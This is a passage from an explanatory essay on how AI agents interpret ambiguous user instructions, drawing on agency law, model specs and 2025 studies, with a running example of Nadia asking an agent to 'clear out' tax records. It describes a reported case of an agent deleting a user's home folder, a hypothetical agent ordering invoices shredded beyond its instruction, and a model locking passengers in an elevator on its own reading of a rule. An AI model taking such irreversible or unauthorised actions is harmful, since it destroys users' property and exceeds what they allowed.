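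Both companies also have to decide whose intention counts, because the business that builds a product on a model gives it instructions that usually outrank the user's. In Anthropic's example, an airline tells its customer service assistant not to discuss the weather. The instruction looks odd out of context, but a new employee would guess that the airline did not want to seem to be predicting delays, and Claude should make the same kind of assumption. This is a reasonable recipient test in which the recipient is a new employee who trusts that the business has ordinary reasons for its rules. If the company that supplies Nadia's accounting software has forbidden its agent to delete tax records, her instruction cannot authorise deletion, whatever she meant by it.

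Reading for purpose has its own risk. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepts that models have to follow the spirit of their rules and are good at working out what people mean. But he doubts that this is enough for very capable systems, which might reason from the spirit of a rule to conclusions its writers would reject. He was discussing an earlier version of the Model Spec, and the later limits on autonomy partly address his concern, but only if the model does not interpret those limits just as freely.

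### How interpretive rules change a model's judgments

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) shows how an AI agent can apply the same ambiguous rule in different ways. In its example, GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, controlled an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to harm a person or, through inaction, let a person come to harm. Passengers had told the model about a deadly virus and a strict lockdown. When a couple got in and insisted on going to the lobby, the model locked them inside for their own safety. Later, told that time had passed, it let them out under the same law because keeping them there might do more harm.

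The researchers focused mainly on constitutional AI, a training method in which one model judges another's answers against written principles. A principle such as "minimize harm" could cover only physical injury, or also hurt feelings and damaged reputations. If the judging model switches between these readings, the model in training receives inconsistent signals. Courts face the same problem, but they have precedents, appeals and records of what legislators intended. The researchers found little in constitutional AI that corresponded to these.

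He et al. tested two remedies for ambiguous rules, both borrowed from law. In the first, they repeatedly rewrote a rule until a panel of reasonable interpreters disagreed less about it, much as an agency issues detailed regulations under a vague statute. In the second, they left the rule unchanged and told the models how to interpret it, as courts do with maxims for reading statutes. They tested both on 5,000 situations drawn from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and measured disagreement by entropy. Entropy is zero when everyone gives the same answer and, with two possible answers, rises to one when the panel splits evenly. They report that both remedies significantly reduced entropy.

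Suppose ten models read Nadia's instruction, and six choose deletion and four archiving. The entropy is 0.97. Now add a rule of interpretation: "If a word covers both a step the user can undo and one she cannot, choose the one she can undo." If nine models then choose archiving, entropy falls to 0.47. (These figures are invented, because the experiment concerned judgments about rules and not instructions to agents.)

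Greater agreement makes the agents more predictable, which is one of the main reasons for an outside standard, but it does not show that they have understood Nadia. A rule that made all ten choose deletion would reduce the entropy to zero but destroy her records. Developers may be tempted to settle for consistency because it is easier to measure than intention, requiring only a panel of models.

### Can models tell what users want?

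Following the user's intention makes sense only if agents can estimate it reasonably well and recognize when they cannot. Several experiments in 2025 tested these abilities by removing information from a request and observing what models did.

In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues gave coding agents bug reports with much of the detail removed. When the agents could question a simulated user who had the full report, they recovered important information and made better repairs. But the models had trouble telling complete reports from incomplete ones, so they could not be relied on to judge when to ask.

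Laban and colleagues found a related weakness in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split complete instructions into pieces and gave models one piece per message. Average performance across six kinds of task was 39 per cent lower than when the full instructions came in a single message. The models often guessed at missing details, answered too early and then relied too much on that first answer. An agent that starts deleting before Nadia finishes explaining would make the same mistake, with worse consequences.

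Models can also guess well by luck or habit. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang et al.) found that models met unstated requirements about 41 per cent of the time. But prompts that left requirements out were about twice as likely to produce worse results when the model or wording changed. An agent that has always guessed that "clear out" means "archive" may therefore guess differently after an update.

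These studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do considerably better. Their simulated users also had definite goals and answered questions honestly, whereas Nadia may not have decided what she wants. In Arbel and Hoffman's more recent test with hidden contract terms, the models did far better when the parties had agreed to something usual. This may remain a reason for caution even as models improve, because a model with the same tendency will serve typical users well but misread those who want something different.

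OpenAI has tested how well its models' answers comply with the *Model Spec*, and later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. Those tests covered only text conversations, so they don't show how well agents comply when they act on a user's files.

An agent can understand an instruction and still make a mistake in carrying it out. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. According to Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), this happened most often when users had given the model full access without the usual protections. The model deleted the user's home folder by mistake while trying to set up a temporary folder. No standard of interpretation would have prevented that. Backups and restricted access would have helped, and they would also protect Nadia if an agent understood her instruction but deleted the wrong folder by mistake.

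### What the storage company can assume

So far only Nadia could lose anything. Suppose her firm also keeps paper copies of its invoices with a storage company. The agent reads "clear out" too broadly and emails the company from the firm's account, telling it to shred last year's invoices. The company shreds them and charges £80.

The agent had no good reason to think that Nadia meant the paper copies. The company, however, received a clear order from a customer's usual address. Under the rule of apparent authority, a principal is bound by an agent's act if the third party reasonably believed that the agent had authority and the belief can be traced to something the principal did. A court that applied this rule to software by analogy would probably make Nadia pay the £80, because she had connected the agent to that account. Ayer was in a similar position because he had chosen to send his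 offer by telegraph. Like Ayer's customer, the company is protected only if its belief was reasonable. If Nadia had written to the company a week earlier asking it to keep everything until the tax inspection was over, it should have checked with her before shredding.

The company's reasonable belief settles only its claim against Nadia and does not excuse the agent's mistake. Whether the developer must compensate Nadia for the fee and the lost records depends on her contract with the developer and on who was at fault. The files the agent had read would be important evidence in that dispute. Neither those files nor any reasoning in the agent's logs affects what the company could understand from the email, because the company saw none of this material.

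An agent therefore has to choose its words more carefully than Nadia did. Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation without representing that side's interests, and part of being honest is choosing words that a stranger will not misread. Nadia can say "clear out" to an agent that has seen her archive folder and can tell what she means. But if she wants the paper copies moved to a cheaper warehouse, the agent should not simply forward her phrase to the storage company, which has never seen that folder and might shred the copies.
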